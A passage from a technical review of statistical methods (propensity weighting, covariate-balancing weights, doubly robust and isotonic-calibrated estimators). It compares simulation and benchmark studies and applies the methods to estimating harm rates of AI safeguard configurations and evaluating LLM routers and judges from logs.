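The last row matters for safety research because outcomes there are often yes or no, and analysts usually model them with logistic regression. In a logistic model, the effect of a coefficient error on a prediction m̄ is proportional to m̄(1 − m̄). D_α is therefore the imbalance in m̄(1 − m̄) · f(X), and weights that balance only f(X) can leave it far from zero. For example, with weights of 3, 5 and 9, A's score-2 conversations count as 900, but the log contains only 800, and m̄(1 − m̄) is by far the largest at that score. Weights from a correct assignment model avoid this problem because they balance every function of X on average.

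An analyst could balance m̄(1 − m̄) · f(X) directly, but the propensities would then depend on the outcomes. Xu and Tan keep outcome data out of the assignment model so that outcome modelling can't bias it. They mention other methods, based on sample splitting or repeated rounds of fitting, that could give doubly robust intervals with nonlinear outcome models.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the linear model has the stronger guarantee but is less plausible. In the worked example, it predicts a harm rate of −0.7% at score 0. A logistic outcome model with the same weights predicts rates of 0.6%, 3.5% and 19.2%, and gives an overall estimate of 5.2%, much closer to the true 5.1%. Because both outcome models and the assignment model are wrong, neither estimate's confidence interval is guaranteed to be valid. The choice of outcome model matters less when the covariates are a few categories, because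 a linear or logistic model with an indicator for every combination can then represent any set of harm rates.

Validity also depends on the target population. Wang and colleagues list doubly robust estimators for the whole population and for the cases in one arm, but none for populations defined by trimming or overlap weights. Those populations depend on the propensities, so a wrong assignment model changes what the analyst is estimating.

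### Intervals for machine-learning models

Random forests and neural networks don't have a short list of coefficients to which these equations could apply. Mark van der Laan proposed a different route in 2014, and David Benkeser and co-authors developed it in 2017. They extended TMLE with small additional regressions, which relate each model's errors to the other model's predictions, and repeated the updates until the errors no longer interfered. Lars van der Laan and the other two authors of the 2024 paper consider this procedure hard to analyse and slow on large data sets. They propose a simpler one:

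1. Fit both models with any machine-learning method, using cross-fitting.
2. Replace arm a's outcome predictions with the non-decreasing step function of them that best fits the outcomes in that arm.
3. Do the same for the propensities, fitting them to the indicator of whether each case received a.
4. Put the adjusted predictions and propensities into the AIPW formula.
5. Resample the cases many times, repeat steps 2 to 4 without refitting the original models, and use the spread of the estimates as the standard error.

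Fitting a non-decreasing function in this way is called isotonic regression. The paper uses "calibration" in the machine-learning sense, where the average outcome among cases with the same prediction equals that prediction. We can call the new procedure *isotonic calibration* to distinguish it from calibration by balance equations.

Suppose the outcome model is accurate but the assignment model is poor. After step 2, the outcome errors in arm a average zero at every predicted value, so any error in the weights that depends only on the outcome prediction cancels out. The rest of the error in the weights could still be related to the remaining outcome errors. The proof assumes that the resulting bias is at most of the order of the outcome model's squared error, an assumption van der Laan and colleagues call partial orthogonality. The intervals then stay valid if one model's error shrinks faster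 than n^(−1/4), even if the other model converges slowly or to the wrong function.

Under partial orthogonality, the outcome function can be much less smooth. With ten covariates and a propensity function that has only two derivatives, the usual condition on the product of the errors would require the outcome function to have more than 12.5 derivatives, but under partial orthogonality more than five are enough. The analyst can't check this assumption directly, because it involves the true functions, but the usual condition can't be improved without assuming some additional structure.

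Isotonic calibration works perfectly in the worked example. The logistic propensities for A fall as the score rises, as the true ones do, so the step function replaces them with A's actual shares of 0.35, 1/6 and 0.125. It likewise replaces the straight line's predictions with the actual rates of 1%, 2% and 20%, and the estimate is 5.1%. But this example is unusually favourable, because both wrong models put the three scores in the right order. With many covariates, a wrong model may rank prompts incorrectly, and isotonic calibration cannot reorder them because it fits a non-decreasing function.

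The guarantee is also weaker when one model stays wrong. The interval approaches its stated coverage for any fixed process that generates the log, but for some very similar processes this may take an arbitrarily large sample. The problem grows with the model's error and disappears when both models converge to the truth.

Van der Laan and colleagues tested isotonic calibration only with two arms. In one experiment, they made one model wrong and simulated 5,000 data sets for each sample size from 250 to 10,000. Isotonic calibration had less bias and better coverage than ordinary AIPW. Its intervals needed the corrected standard error, because the simple one made them too narrow or too wide, depending on which model was wrong.

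They also used benchmarks with real covariates and estimated both models with boosted trees. The table gives six of the nine results in their main text. Error is the root mean squared error relative to the average size of the effect.

| Benchmark | Coverage, AIPW | Coverage, isotonic | Error, AIPW | Error, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 causal inference challenge, setting 18 | 21% | 71% | 1.01 | 0.61 |
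| 2017 causal inference challenge, setting 20 | 29% | 89% | 2.16 | 1.48 |
| Job training, CPS comparison group | 14% | 65% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Job training, PSID comparison group | 48% | 83% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Infant health programme | 58% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Twins | 96% | 96% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Isotonic calibration often greatly improved coverage, but in eight of the nine results its 95% intervals still contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In the job-training data, it reduced the bias but increased the overall error. Only 167 of 16,177 people in the CPS version were treated, and 175 of 2,675 in the PSID version. A developer with a rare configuration might see the same trade-off.

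### Simulated coverage with four arms

Xu and Tan tested their doubly robust intervals with four arms, 1,000 cases and 1,000 repetitions. Assignment depended on four covariates, and the outcome in each arm depended on four. The analyst had 50 or 300 covariates to choose from. To make a model wrong, Xu and Tan generated the data from nonlinear functions of the covariates while the analyst used the original covariates. These functions were always increasing, so the wrong model looked nearly right in standard diagnostic checks.

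They compared calibration with two versions of AIPW fitted by penalised likelihood. One fitted a separate lasso outcome model for each arm, and the other used a group lasso that selected covariates for all arms together. Here is the coverage of nominal 95% intervals with 300 covariates:

| Wrong model | Calibration, fourth arm | Separate lasso, fourth arm | Group lasso, fourth arm | Calibration, mean of four arms | Separate lasso, mean | Group lasso, mean |
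|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.0% | 76.4% | 83.1% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Outcome | 85.6% | 74.0% | 75.7% | 88.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Assignment | 93.0% | 82.3% | 86.5% | 92.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

Calibration had the best coverage in every comparison. The differences were largest in the fourth arm and small in the first. With both models right, for example, the three methods' intervals covered the first arm's mean 92.8%, 91.0% and 92.5% of the time.

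Every method's coverage was also too low when both models were right, so misspecification is not the only cause. The growth condition in the previous section requires a quantity to be much smaller than √n, but here it is about 4.8 times √n, counting the ten nonzero terms (including intercepts) in the two correct models for the fourth arm. The simulation was therefore probably not close to the large-sample limit. Reducing the number of candidates to 50 raised calibration's coverage in the fourth arm from 90.0% to 91.7% with both models right, and from 85.6% to 90.2% with a wrong outcome model.

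Calibration's intervals covered the truth only 85.6% of the time, more because they were too narrow than because the estimates were biased. The estimates were 0.044 too low on average and had a standard deviation of 0.102, but the typical reported standard error was only 0.084. Removing the bias alone would have raised coverage to about 89%, while correcting the standard error alone would have raised it to about 93%. For the separate lasso, the bias was twice as large and reduced coverage about as much as the narrow intervals did.

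A wrong assignment model doesn't improve an interval, even though coverage was higher with one than with both models right. Changing the assignment process also changed which cases each arm received, and the estimates became less variable. The table is therefore better for comparing methods within a row than for comparing rows. Xu and Tan did not simulate both models being wrong. They also used continuous outcomes, so they didn't test the weaker guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes.

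### An application with six arms

Xu and Tan also studied smoking during pregnancy, using 411,609 births in Pennsylvania from 1989 to 1991. The six arms ranged from no cigarettes to more than 20 a day, and the smallest contained 3,966 births. The outcome was the logarithm of birth weight, and the models could use 399 covariates and interactions.

On the full data, calibration and the two likelihood methods gave similar estimates. Calibration-adjusted birth weight was about 8% lower for the heaviest smokers than for non-smokers. The standard errors differed more. For 11 to 15 cigarettes a day, the standard error was 0.0042 with calibration, compared with 0.0036 and 0.0037 with the likelihood methods.

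To find out which standard errors were more accurate, Xu and Tan drew 1,000 subsamples, each about 1/25 the size of the full data. For the heaviest smokers, who numbered 159 in each subsample, calibration's nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 94.0%, compared with 88.6% for the separate lasso and 88.9% for the group lasso. For the non-smokers, who numbered 13,587, all three methods had coverage between 94% and 96%.

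The true means are unknown, so Xu and Tan measured coverage against each method's own average over the subsamples. This tests whether the standard errors match the spread of the estimates, but would not detect a bias common to all the subsamples. The results also depended on the penalty. In the small arms, the penalty with the lowest cross-validation error kept too many covariates for the number of births, so Xu and Tan used a stronger one. A developer with a rarely used safeguard would need to check for the same problem.

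### Why a larger log can make the interval worse

If both models are wrong, calibration with a linear outcome model still gives an interval with the right width for large logs, but the interval is centred on the wrong number. For A, this number is 5.53% instead of 5.10%, a bias of 0.43 points. More data from the same process narrows the interval without moving its centre:

| Conversations in the log | Standard error, in points | Typical 95% interval | Chance of containing 5.10% |
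|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.97 | 3.63% to 7.42% | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.31 | 4.92% to 6.13% | 72% |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 5.15% to 5.90% | 41% |
| 400,000 | 0.10 | 5.34% to 5.71% | Under 1% |

These figures use the weights of 3, 5 and 9, the weighted line, and a normal approximation for the chance. At 4,000 conversations, the bias is less than half a standard error and hardly affects coverage. The bias equals the standard error at about 21,000 conversations and is more than four times as large at 400,000. A simulation with a few thousand cases can therefore show nearly correct coverage for a method whose intervals would almost always miss the true value in a company's full log.

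The analyst should use the extra data to improve the models as well as to narrow the interval. To keep coverage at 93% with 400,000 conversations, the bias would have to fall to about 0.04 points. Adding the squared score would again remove the bias entirely. The log of 4,000 already contains a sign that the line is wrong. At score 1, the line predicts about 16 harmful conversations among A's 200, but there were only 4. The error may be harder to find in a real log, as it was by design in Xu and Tan's simulation.

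Whether the remaining bias matters depends on the decision. In the worked example the ranking is still right, so the company would correctly choose C. But if the company required a harm rate below 5.3%, it would wrongly rule out A based on the interval from 400,000 conversations. And if the true harm rates of two safeguards differed by 0.3 points, a bias of this size in one estimate could reverse their order, with intervals narrow enough to make the wrong ranking look certain.

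## Have balancing weights beaten propensity models in direct comparisons?

Balancing weights have usually done better than plain IPW with a simple logistic assignment model. When both also use a good outcome model, the difference has mostly been small. Modest changes in a simulation's design can reverse either result, and nearly all the simulations had only one or two arms.

### Two models that are both slightly wrong

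Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, ran the best-known test of doubly robust methods. They simulated a population with a mean outcome of 210 and hid the outcomes of about half the cases. Estimating the population mean from the visible outcomes is the same problem as estimating configuration A's mean outcome across all conversations from only those it handled.

The outcome and the log-odds of observing it were both linear in four hidden covariates. The analyst received distorted versions of these covariates and used them in a linear outcome model and a logistic assignment model. Both models were wrong but looked sound. In a typical sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and each model's linear predictor had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true one. Without adjustment, the average observed outcome was 200, 10 below the true mean.

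Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of each size. With both models wrong, they found these errors:

| Method | Root mean squared error, 200 cases | Root mean squared error, 1,000 cases | Median absolute error, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression alone | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Regression with propensity classes as extra covariates | 3.51 | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| Regression weighted by inverse propensities | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.98 |
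| IPW with normalised weights | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| AIPW | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

Regression alone beat every doubly robust method. AIPW's error of 157 is more than four times the standard deviation of the outcome, and IPW's error of 12.1 is larger than the error from making no adjustment. A few samples with very large weights caused most of this error, and larger samples were more likely to contain such a weight. AIPW worked well when at least one model was right, with an error between 1.17 and 1.75 for 1,000 cases.

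Regression was also biased: with 1,000 cases, its bias was 56% of its standard deviation, above the 40% at which Kang and Schafer say intervals begin to deteriorate. They compared only the estimates, not the coverage of intervals.

### Why reversing the data reversed the result

In *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) repeated the simulation and found that the weights were extremely variable. In one sample, a case with a visible outcome had a fitted propensity below 1 in 17,000. They then swapped the two groups, so that the analyst saw only the previously hidden outcomes. In this version, regression had more bias and a larger mean squared error than every doubly robust method they tried.

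Configurations A and C in the worked example show the same reversal. Each estimate below uses a straight-line outcome model, and the weights come from logistic models that are linear in the risk score.

| Configuration | Straight line alone | AIPW, calibrated weights | AIPW, maximum-likelihood weights | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.25% | 5.53% | 5.58% | 5.10% |
| C | 2.75% | 2.89% | 2.87% | 3.10% |

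For A, the line alone is closest to the truth. Its estimate is 0.15 points too high, and both sets of weights raise it by about 0.3 points more. They give too little weight to score 1, where the line predicts too much harm, and too much to score 2, where it predicts too little. For C, the line's estimate is 0.35 points too low. The two sets of weights raise it by 0.14 and 0.12 points, so both versions of AIPW are closer to the truth than the line alone.

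A's line does well mainly because its errors nearly cancel. In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) explain their own result the same way. Their regression's predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and these errors roughly cancelled among the cases with hidden outcomes. The pattern of errors was also similar in both groups, so the assignment model had little to correct.

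Robins and colleagues suggested that the original design favoured regression, either by luck or by choice. Kang and Schafer replied that they had modelled it on a study of dieting among adolescents and expected it to show the benefits of using two models. An analyst with a real log cannot swap the groups to find out which case applies. When weights vary this much, Robins and colleagues recommend that the analyst either give up on estimating the mean or report how the answer changes across several models and estimators.

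The dispute also bears on balancing weights, because least-squares regression is equivalent to using the weights with the smallest sum of squares that balance the covariates. Robins and colleagues equivalently note that regression is doubly robust if the assignment model is linear in the *inverse* propensity. This form of balancing therefore did better than the alternatives in the original test but worse in the reversed one.

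Balance also helped when Robins and colleagues added it to a logistic assignment model. They added one coefficient, chosen so that the weights balanced the outcome model's predictions. With both models wrong and 1,000 cases, this reduced the error of normalised AIPW from 13.9 to 3.8. Regression's error in the same test was 1.7.

Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, describe the disagreement as one between an established school that models outcomes and another that weights cases. They also propose a compromise that uses inverse propensities where they are moderate and outcome predictions where propensities are small.

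### Balancing weights against logistic propensities

The largest direct comparison comes from Snap, the maker of Snapchat. In *Balancing Approach for Causal Inference at Scale*, Lin, Chao and colleagues (2023) took nine weeks of user data with 487 covariates, mostly weekly measures of activity. They simulated each user's assignment to one of two groups and their later activity, with no true effect of group on activity. The simulated relationships were linear, linear with interactions, or taken from a random forest. For each, they drew 100 data sets at sample sizes from 10,000 to 1 million.

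The study compared two balancing methods, entropy balancing and MicroSynth (a form of stable balancing weights), with logistic IPW and a version of CBPS that combines balance equations with maximum likelihood. Entropy balancing and MicroSynth balanced only the covariate averages. All four methods estimated the effect on the treated.

With 100,000 users, the balancing methods had much less bias than IPW and CBPS in all three settings, and their variance was similar or smaller. This held even when the true relationships included interactions that the methods had not balanced. CBPS had more bias than IPW and balanced the covariates poorly. A version of CBPS without the likelihood part gave very similar results.

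The advantage disappeared when Lin and colleagues added a linear outcome model. This made IPW and CBPS perform as well as the balancing methods but did not improve the balancing methods, as expected from the equivalence result for exact balance. The comparison therefore supports balancing over plain IPW, but not over doubly robust IPW. It also leaves out flexible propensity models such as boosted trees, which the team considered too computationally demanding to tune at this scale, and it doesn't measure coverage.

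### Energy balancing, kernels and tailored losses

Peyrot, Porcher and Petit (2024), in *Benchmarking covariates balancing methods, a simulation study*, tested smaller samples, again with two arms. They simulated 5,000 data sets for each of 36 scenarios. Each data set had 250 to 2,000 cases, of which 35%, 15% or 5% received the treatment, with ten covariates, a yes-or-no outcome and no true treatment effect.

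The comparison included IPW and three newer methods: energy balancing, kernel optimal matching (a form of kernel balancing), and a tailored loss. For the average effect, the tailored loss method fits a propensity model using the same equations as basic CBPS, but applies them to a much richer set of functions.

With weighting alone, energy balancing had the best overall error. It stayed accurate when confounding was strong and performed best with rare treatments. IPW did best when 35% of cases were treated, but its accuracy fell fastest as the treatment became rarer. The tailored loss generally did worst, mainly because of bias. Adding a correct outcome model made all four methods accurate.

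IPW probably lost partly because of how Peyrot and colleagues handled extreme weights. They removed the cases with the largest 1% of weights and, in their plain weighted averages, did not rescale the remaining weights. For the effect on the treated, IPW was the worst method with these averages but did well with rescaled weights. In the worst scenario for energy balancing, nearly 20% of its estimates with an outcome model fell outside the possible range, and the error figures exclude them.

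The results for confidence intervals are incomplete because all the reported intervals used a standard error that treats the weights as fixed. With it, energy balancing reached 95% coverage when 15% or 35% of cases were treated, and about 89% at worst when 5% were. IPW exceeded 80% in most scenarios, while the other two methods usually fell below that. Peyrot and colleagues did not retest the usual IPW intervals, which account for the fitting of the propensity model, and they found the bootstrap recommended for energy balancing too slow to run.

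The next test used a simulated data set built to resemble a real trial of breastfeeding support. The programme's true average effect on babies' weight at three months was 165 grams, and the raw difference was 196 grams.

| Weights | Weighting alone | With a linear outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| IPW, logistic model | 164.7 | 164.2 |
| Kernel optimal matching | 191.7 | 162.9 |
| Tailored loss | 196.0 | 165.0 |
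| Energy balancing | 6.8 | 7.8 |

The method that had performed best in the simulations now had an error almost as large as the effect itself. Its estimate was far below both the true effect and the raw difference, which suggests a failed computation more than a weakness of balancing. Peyrot and colleagues mention the solver as a possible cause. The kernel and tailored-loss methods gave nearly equal weights within at least one group and so barely adjusted for anything, perhaps because they were poorly tuned. An analyst could have caught these failures before looking at any outcome by checking the covariate averages after weighting.

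Peyrot and colleagues conclude that the newer methods had no significant advantage over IPW. That seems fair for two of them, but energy balancing did better in the simulations than this conclusion suggests. However, an analyst who uses it has to check that its solver has worked.

### Does balance remove the need for a correct propensity model?

Li and Li (2021), in *Propensity score analysis methods with balancing constraints*, used simulations to compare simple IPW with two methods that fit a propensity model under balance constraints and two that balance covariates without a propensity model, entropy balancing and kernel balancing. (They are not the Li and Li who proposed the weights for multiple treatments.)

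They found that a correct propensity model remained important even when the constraints balanced the covariates well. Methods that included a propensity model also tended to do better with many covariates and similar constraints. A good propensity model can help balance functions of the covariates that the constraints omit, and with many covariates, any practical set of constraints omits many such functions.

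Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, tested covariate balancing inside a doubly robust estimator. They estimated what the average outcome would be if a rule chose one of two treatments for each person, much as a router chooses a model for each query. They used a logistic model with three coefficients to try to balance six functions: a constant, two covariates, their squares and their product.

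In 500 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases, the new estimator and ordinary AIPW were both essentially unbiased whenever at least one model was right. When both models were wrong, the new estimator had much less bias and a similar spread. A version with the same balanced propensities but an ordinary least-squares outcome model kept much more of the bias. The improvement therefore depended on choosing the outcome model's coefficients to minimise the estimator's variance, which in this design also happened to reduce the bias.

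Zhang and colleagues also used each estimator to choose the best rule. When both models were wrong, the rules chosen using the new estimator were the best on average with 2,000 or more cases. With 500 cases, the new estimator's extra variability outweighed its reduction in bias.

Better balance may also change little in practice. In records of 1,161 leukaemia patients, the largest standardised difference between the two treatment groups was 0.639 before weighting. Maximum-likelihood weights reduced it to 0.077 and balancing weights to below 0.001. But the estimated time to relapse under the chosen rule was 1,588 days with ordinary AIPW, 1,594 with balanced propensities and least squares, and 1,626 with the full method. The standard errors were about 90 to 115 days, too large to tell these estimates apart.

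### Shorter intervals than with the true propensities

The strongest result in favour of balancing, from October 2026, concerns precision. In *Balancing Covariates for Continuous Treatments by Exploiting Continuity*, Sengupta and Imai (2026) study treatments that vary along a scale, such as a drug's dose or, for a developer, perhaps a limit on how long a model may reason. Their method divides the scale into narrow bins and balances the covariates within each one, assuming that a small change in dose has only a small effect on the outcome.

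In their simulations, they estimated the average outcome under a new way of assigning doses, which differed from the logged one to a low, moderate or high degree. IPW and AIPW both used the *true* propensities, so neither could suffer from a wrong assignment model. In large samples, all three methods reached 95% coverage, but the balancing intervals were shorter:

| Difference from logged assignment | Shorter than IPW by | Shorter than AIPW by |
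|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Moderate | 20.9% | 7.2% |
| High | 26.6% | 10.4% |

IPW would need about 86% more data to match an interval 26.6% shorter than its own. Averaged over the sample sizes, balancing also had a lower mean squared error than IPW, by 9.6%, 33.4% and 41.8% in the three settings.

Balancing can beat methods that use the true propensities because it relies on an assumption about the outcome instead. Sengupta and Imai assume that the outcome is linear in the balanced functions at every dose, so the weights only need to balance those functions, and the method can choose the least variable weights that do so. IPW and AIPW allow for any outcome function, which makes their estimates less precise. Sengupta and Imai prove that balancing has the smallest large-sample variance of the three if the assumption holds and the outcome noise has the same variance for all covariate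 values.

If the balanced functions are wrong, the balancing estimate generally converges to the wrong number, whereas AIPW with the true propensities still converges to the right one. The simulations always used the correct functions for balancing, so they measure the method's gains only when that assumption holds.

### Evidence with more than two arms

Linden, Uysal and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating causal effects for multivalued treatments*, compared regression, propensity weighting and doubly robust methods for several treatment arms. When only the outcome model was wrong, regression did poorly and weighting was unbiased. When only the assignment model was wrong, weighting did poorly, while regression and the doubly robust methods were unbiased. Every method did poorly when both models were wrong. They recommend doubly robust estimation because researchers rarely know which model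 is wrong. The comparison doesn't test whether balancing weights would have done better.

The most relevant multi-arm evidence is Xu and Tan's four-arm simulation, in which calibration gave better coverage than penalised likelihood in every comparison. Applications such as Poulos and colleagues' study of six antipsychotic drugs can show how far methods disagree, but not which is right, because nobody knows the true effects.

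The results for one or two arms are still useful, because the mean for configuration A depends on only two groups, the conversations A handled and all the others. A developer with ten configurations could treat each as one arm of a two-arm problem, where the treated share is often 10% or less. In Peyrot and colleagues' simulations, plain IPW lost accuracy fastest at such low shares.

Contrasts between configurations are harder to judge from such tests, because the errors of two arms can cancel or add up. In the worked example, AIPW with calibrated weights overestimates A by 0.43 points and underestimates C by 0.21, so it estimates the gap between them as 2.64 points instead of 2.0. The estimated gap is 2.71 with maximum-likelihood weights and 2.50 with the straight lines alone. A's line is nearly right and C's is too low, but the lines still give a more accurate gap than either version of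 AIPW.

### What decides the winner

How well balancing weights perform depends heavily on how well the balanced functions describe the outcome. In Kang and Schafer's test, the wrong outcome model still explained 81% of the variance. They contrast this with an earlier simulation by Heejung Bang and James Robins, in which the wrong outcome model explained only 0.1%. Regression could not have worked there, and balancing the same covariates would not have helped. The fitted propensities in that simulation also stayed between 0.25 and 0.5 in large samples, so the doubly robust method had no extreme weights.

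Overlap can matter as much as the models. Kang and Schafer mention a clinical trial with dropout in which the smallest fitted propensities in the two groups were 0.14 and 0.07, and an AIPW-type estimator did slightly better than a method based on outcome models alone. The extreme errors in their own simulation came from propensities hundreds of times smaller.

The result of a comparison can depend on which propensity model is used. Kang and Schafer replaced the logistic curve in their assignment model with one based on a Student's t distribution, which resists outliers better. With 1,000 cases and the wrong covariates, this nearly halved the error of IPW, but the error was still more than three times that of regression. In another reply to their paper, Greg Ridgeway and Daniel McCaffrey used boosted trees for the propensities and added an interaction to the true outcome. The wrong covariates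 had little effect on the boosted propensities, and the methods that used these propensities strongly outperformed regression.

Kang and Schafer objected that this let one side improve its model but not the other. The missing interaction was highly significant in every sample of 200 they examined. Adding it to the regression nearly eliminated the bias and made the error comparable to that of the best doubly robust methods. A fair test would let both sides revise their models in response to the data.

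Analysts can also use the two models to check each other. In a further reply, Zhiqiang Tan changed one covariate so that the regression fitted the visible outcomes almost perfectly but predicted the hidden ones badly. Kang and Schafer plotted the regression's errors against the fitted log-odds of seeing the outcome. The problem was clear in the plot, even though the assignment model behind those log-odds was also wrong. They then added a flexible function of the log-odds to the regression. With 1,000 cases, this reduced the regression's error to 1.27, as good as any of Tan's estimators.

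Flexible methods also need enough data. In Peyrot and colleagues' simulations, random forests did worse than logistic regression, possibly because the samples were small and the relationships mostly linear. At Snap, every method improved markedly as the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000 users. From 100,000 to 1 million, bias changed little but variance kept falling.

### Where propensity models have the advantage

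The case for propensities is clearest when the developer knows them. If a router picks models at random with probabilities that depend on the prompt, and the log records those probabilities, the developer doesn't risk misspecifying an assignment model. AIPW then converges to the right answer without the assumption about the outcome that Sengupta and Imai's balancing weights need.

A correct propensity model also works for every outcome in the log, such as harm, user ratings, cost and response time. Lin and colleagues value balancing partly because Snap can reuse one set of weights for many business measures, whereas doubly robust IPW needs a new outcome model for each. But weights that balance a given set of functions may work for one measure and not another. For example, the calibrated weights for A work for any outcome that changes linearly with the risk score but not for harm, whereas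 the true inverse propensities work for both.

Propensity models can also use any classifier that produces probabilities, including one that reads the whole prompt, so the analyst doesn't have to list which functions of the covariates matter. The analyst still has to check the result. When Lin and colleagues tuned their logistic model for the best covariate balance in the linear setting, they selected neither the correct model nor the least biased one.

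Fitting a propensity model is also often easier. Peyrot and colleagues had to write their own code for two of the three newer methods, and the automatic tuning for kernel optimal matching sometimes crashed. On a million users, Meta's package for CBPS took 433 minutes, compared with less than one minute for logistic regression before tuning. These problems come more from the software than from the methods themselves, since Snap's own version of MicroSynth took about a minute.

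A classifier returns propensities even when exact balance is impossible, as it often was in Tan's simulations. Before relying on these propensities for a rarely used configuration, the developer should check which prompts that configuration hardly ever handled.

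## What have tests on language-model data shown?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to use covariate-balancing weights to compare several safeguards, refusal settings or safety-training variants from ordinary logs. Published tests on language-model data use outcome models and propensities instead. Only two of these tests let a reader separate the effect of the propensity weighting from that of the outcome model, and in both the weighting added little or nothing.

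### Routers trained on biased logs

Tsiourvas and colleagues tested the most configurations. They used two public benchmarks in which every model had answered every prompt: RouterBench, with 11 models, and SPROUT, with 13 models and 44,241 prompts. To imitate a log, they kept one model's answer per prompt and hid the rest. They picked that model at random, with probability proportional to exp(accuracy), where accuracy was the model's score on that prompt.

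If answers score 0 or 1, a model that is right is at most 2.7 times as likely to be picked for the simulated log as one that is wrong. With 13 models, every propensity lies between about 3% and 18%, so overlap is excellent. But the choice depends on whether the model got that prompt right, which the covariates can't fully reveal. The covariates are an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes from the prompt's text. If a model answers half of a group of similar prompts correctly, its correct answers are about 2.5 times as likely to be logged as its wrong ones, so its logged success rate in that group is about 71%. Adjusting for the embedding cannot remove this error, so the simulation violates the assumption of no unrecorded confounding that Tsiourvas and colleagues make in their theory. The damage may be limited because the distortion mostly preserves the order of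 the models. For example, a true rate of 80% becomes about 91%, which is still higher than the 71% logged for a model with a true rate of 50%.

They corrected for the biased choice by fitting an outcome model for each LLM and estimating the propensities with boosted trees, limiting extreme values. They then computed an AIPW score for every prompt and model, and trained a router on these scores. The table shows how far each router's utility on SPROUT fell below that of a router trained on all the answers, averaged over ten simulated logs. Utility is accuracy minus a penalty for cost, in percentage points.

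| Router | Shortfall, no cost penalty | Shortfall, medium penalty | Shortfall, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without correction | 19.11 | 12.89 | 19.86 |
| Outcome models only, neural network | 2.65 | 3.78 | 4.50 |
| Outcome models only, nearest neighbours | 1.47 | 3.59 | 1.84 |
| Doubly robust scores, highest prediction wins | 2.45 | 3.39 | 4.27 |
| Doubly robust scores, trained to minimise regret | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.88 |

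The baseline's poor results aren't strong evidence for causal correction, because the outcome-only routers do better without using propensities. Errors in predicting cost can't explain the gap either, since the baseline trails by just as much when cost carries no penalty. The routers in the second and fourth rows give a cleaner comparison, because both choose the model with the highest predicted utility and only the fourth uses propensities. Across eleven cost settings, the doubly robust scores improved utility by 0.02 to 0.51 points, always less than the variation between simulated logs. The gains were small because overlap was good and the outcome model was flexible, which left little for the weights to correct.

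Most of the remaining gain came from how the router used the scores. Individual scores are very noisy. A model with a propensity of 1/13 and a predicted accuracy of 0.7 scores 4.6 when it answers correctly and −8.4 when it doesn't. One version of the router treated the highest-scoring model for each prompt as the correct choice, so one lucky response could decide the label. Another maximised the average score of the models it chose, which lets the noise cancel over many prompts. The averaging version did better at ten of the eleven cost settings.

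The experiment measured the quality of routing decisions. It didn't include balancing weights or check whether confidence intervals for the models' average performance contained the true values.

### Reweighting one model's responses

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ask how well logs from one model can predict the quality of others. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five policies, as they call the configurations:

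- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, which served as the logged model;
- a clone of it with a different random seed;
- the same model with a modified system prompt;
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B;
- a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality responses.

GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. These scores served as the ground truth, so the tests measured agreement with GPT-5 rather than with human users. GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper judge, also scored every response. Landesberg and Narayan tested how well 13 estimators could rank the policies using the cheaper scores and varying shares of GPT-5's. They used samples of 500 to about 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 scores for 5% to 100% of them.

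"Calibrated" has two meanings in their work. They calibrate the *judge* by fitting a non-decreasing function that maps its scores to GPT-5's on the labelled responses. A second version also uses response length, because language-model judges tend to favour long answers. They calibrate the *weights* by smoothing them against the judge's score. Their algorithm fits one increasing and one decreasing function of the score to the raw weights, mixes these with a constant to minimise variance, and rescales the result to average one. Neither kind of calibration uses balance equations. Smoothing the weights doesn't balance covariates, because the judge scores a response after the model has written it, and nothing in the procedure gives coding prompts, for example, their proper share of the weight.

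| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Log only, raw weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Log only, smoothed weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights | 90.9% | 0.022 |
| Fresh responses, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights, length added | 94.1% | 0.026 |
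| Fresh responses, calibrated judge, length added | 94.4% | 0.026 |

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1 and exclude the deliberately bad policy. The rankings include it, and the four of the ten pairs that involve it should be easy to rank.

Smoothing the weights raised the doubly robust estimator's accuracy by 12.6 points. But this estimator also used fresh responses from each policy and relied on the log only for the correction term. Fresh responses alone did slightly better than the combination, so smoothing seems to have made the log harmless but not informative. This fits the second row, where smoothed weights gave a small error but ranked the policies no better than chance. When the weights are nearly equal, every policy's estimate is close to the logged model's average, which is a decent guess for four policies of similar quality but doesn't help rank them.

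Calibrating the judge barely improved the ranking, but it improved the coverage of the confidence intervals. Nominal 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value. With a calibrated judge and ordinary standard errors, coverage was 15% to 52%, because those standard errors did not include the uncertainty in the calibration. Coverage rose to about 95% when Landesberg and Narayan refitted the calibration in every bootstrap sample and added the average error on the labelled responses to the estimate. This corrected estimator is a form of AIPW in which the "treatment" is having a GPT-5 label. The propensity is known because the analyst decides which responses to label.

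### Why weights over whole responses behave badly

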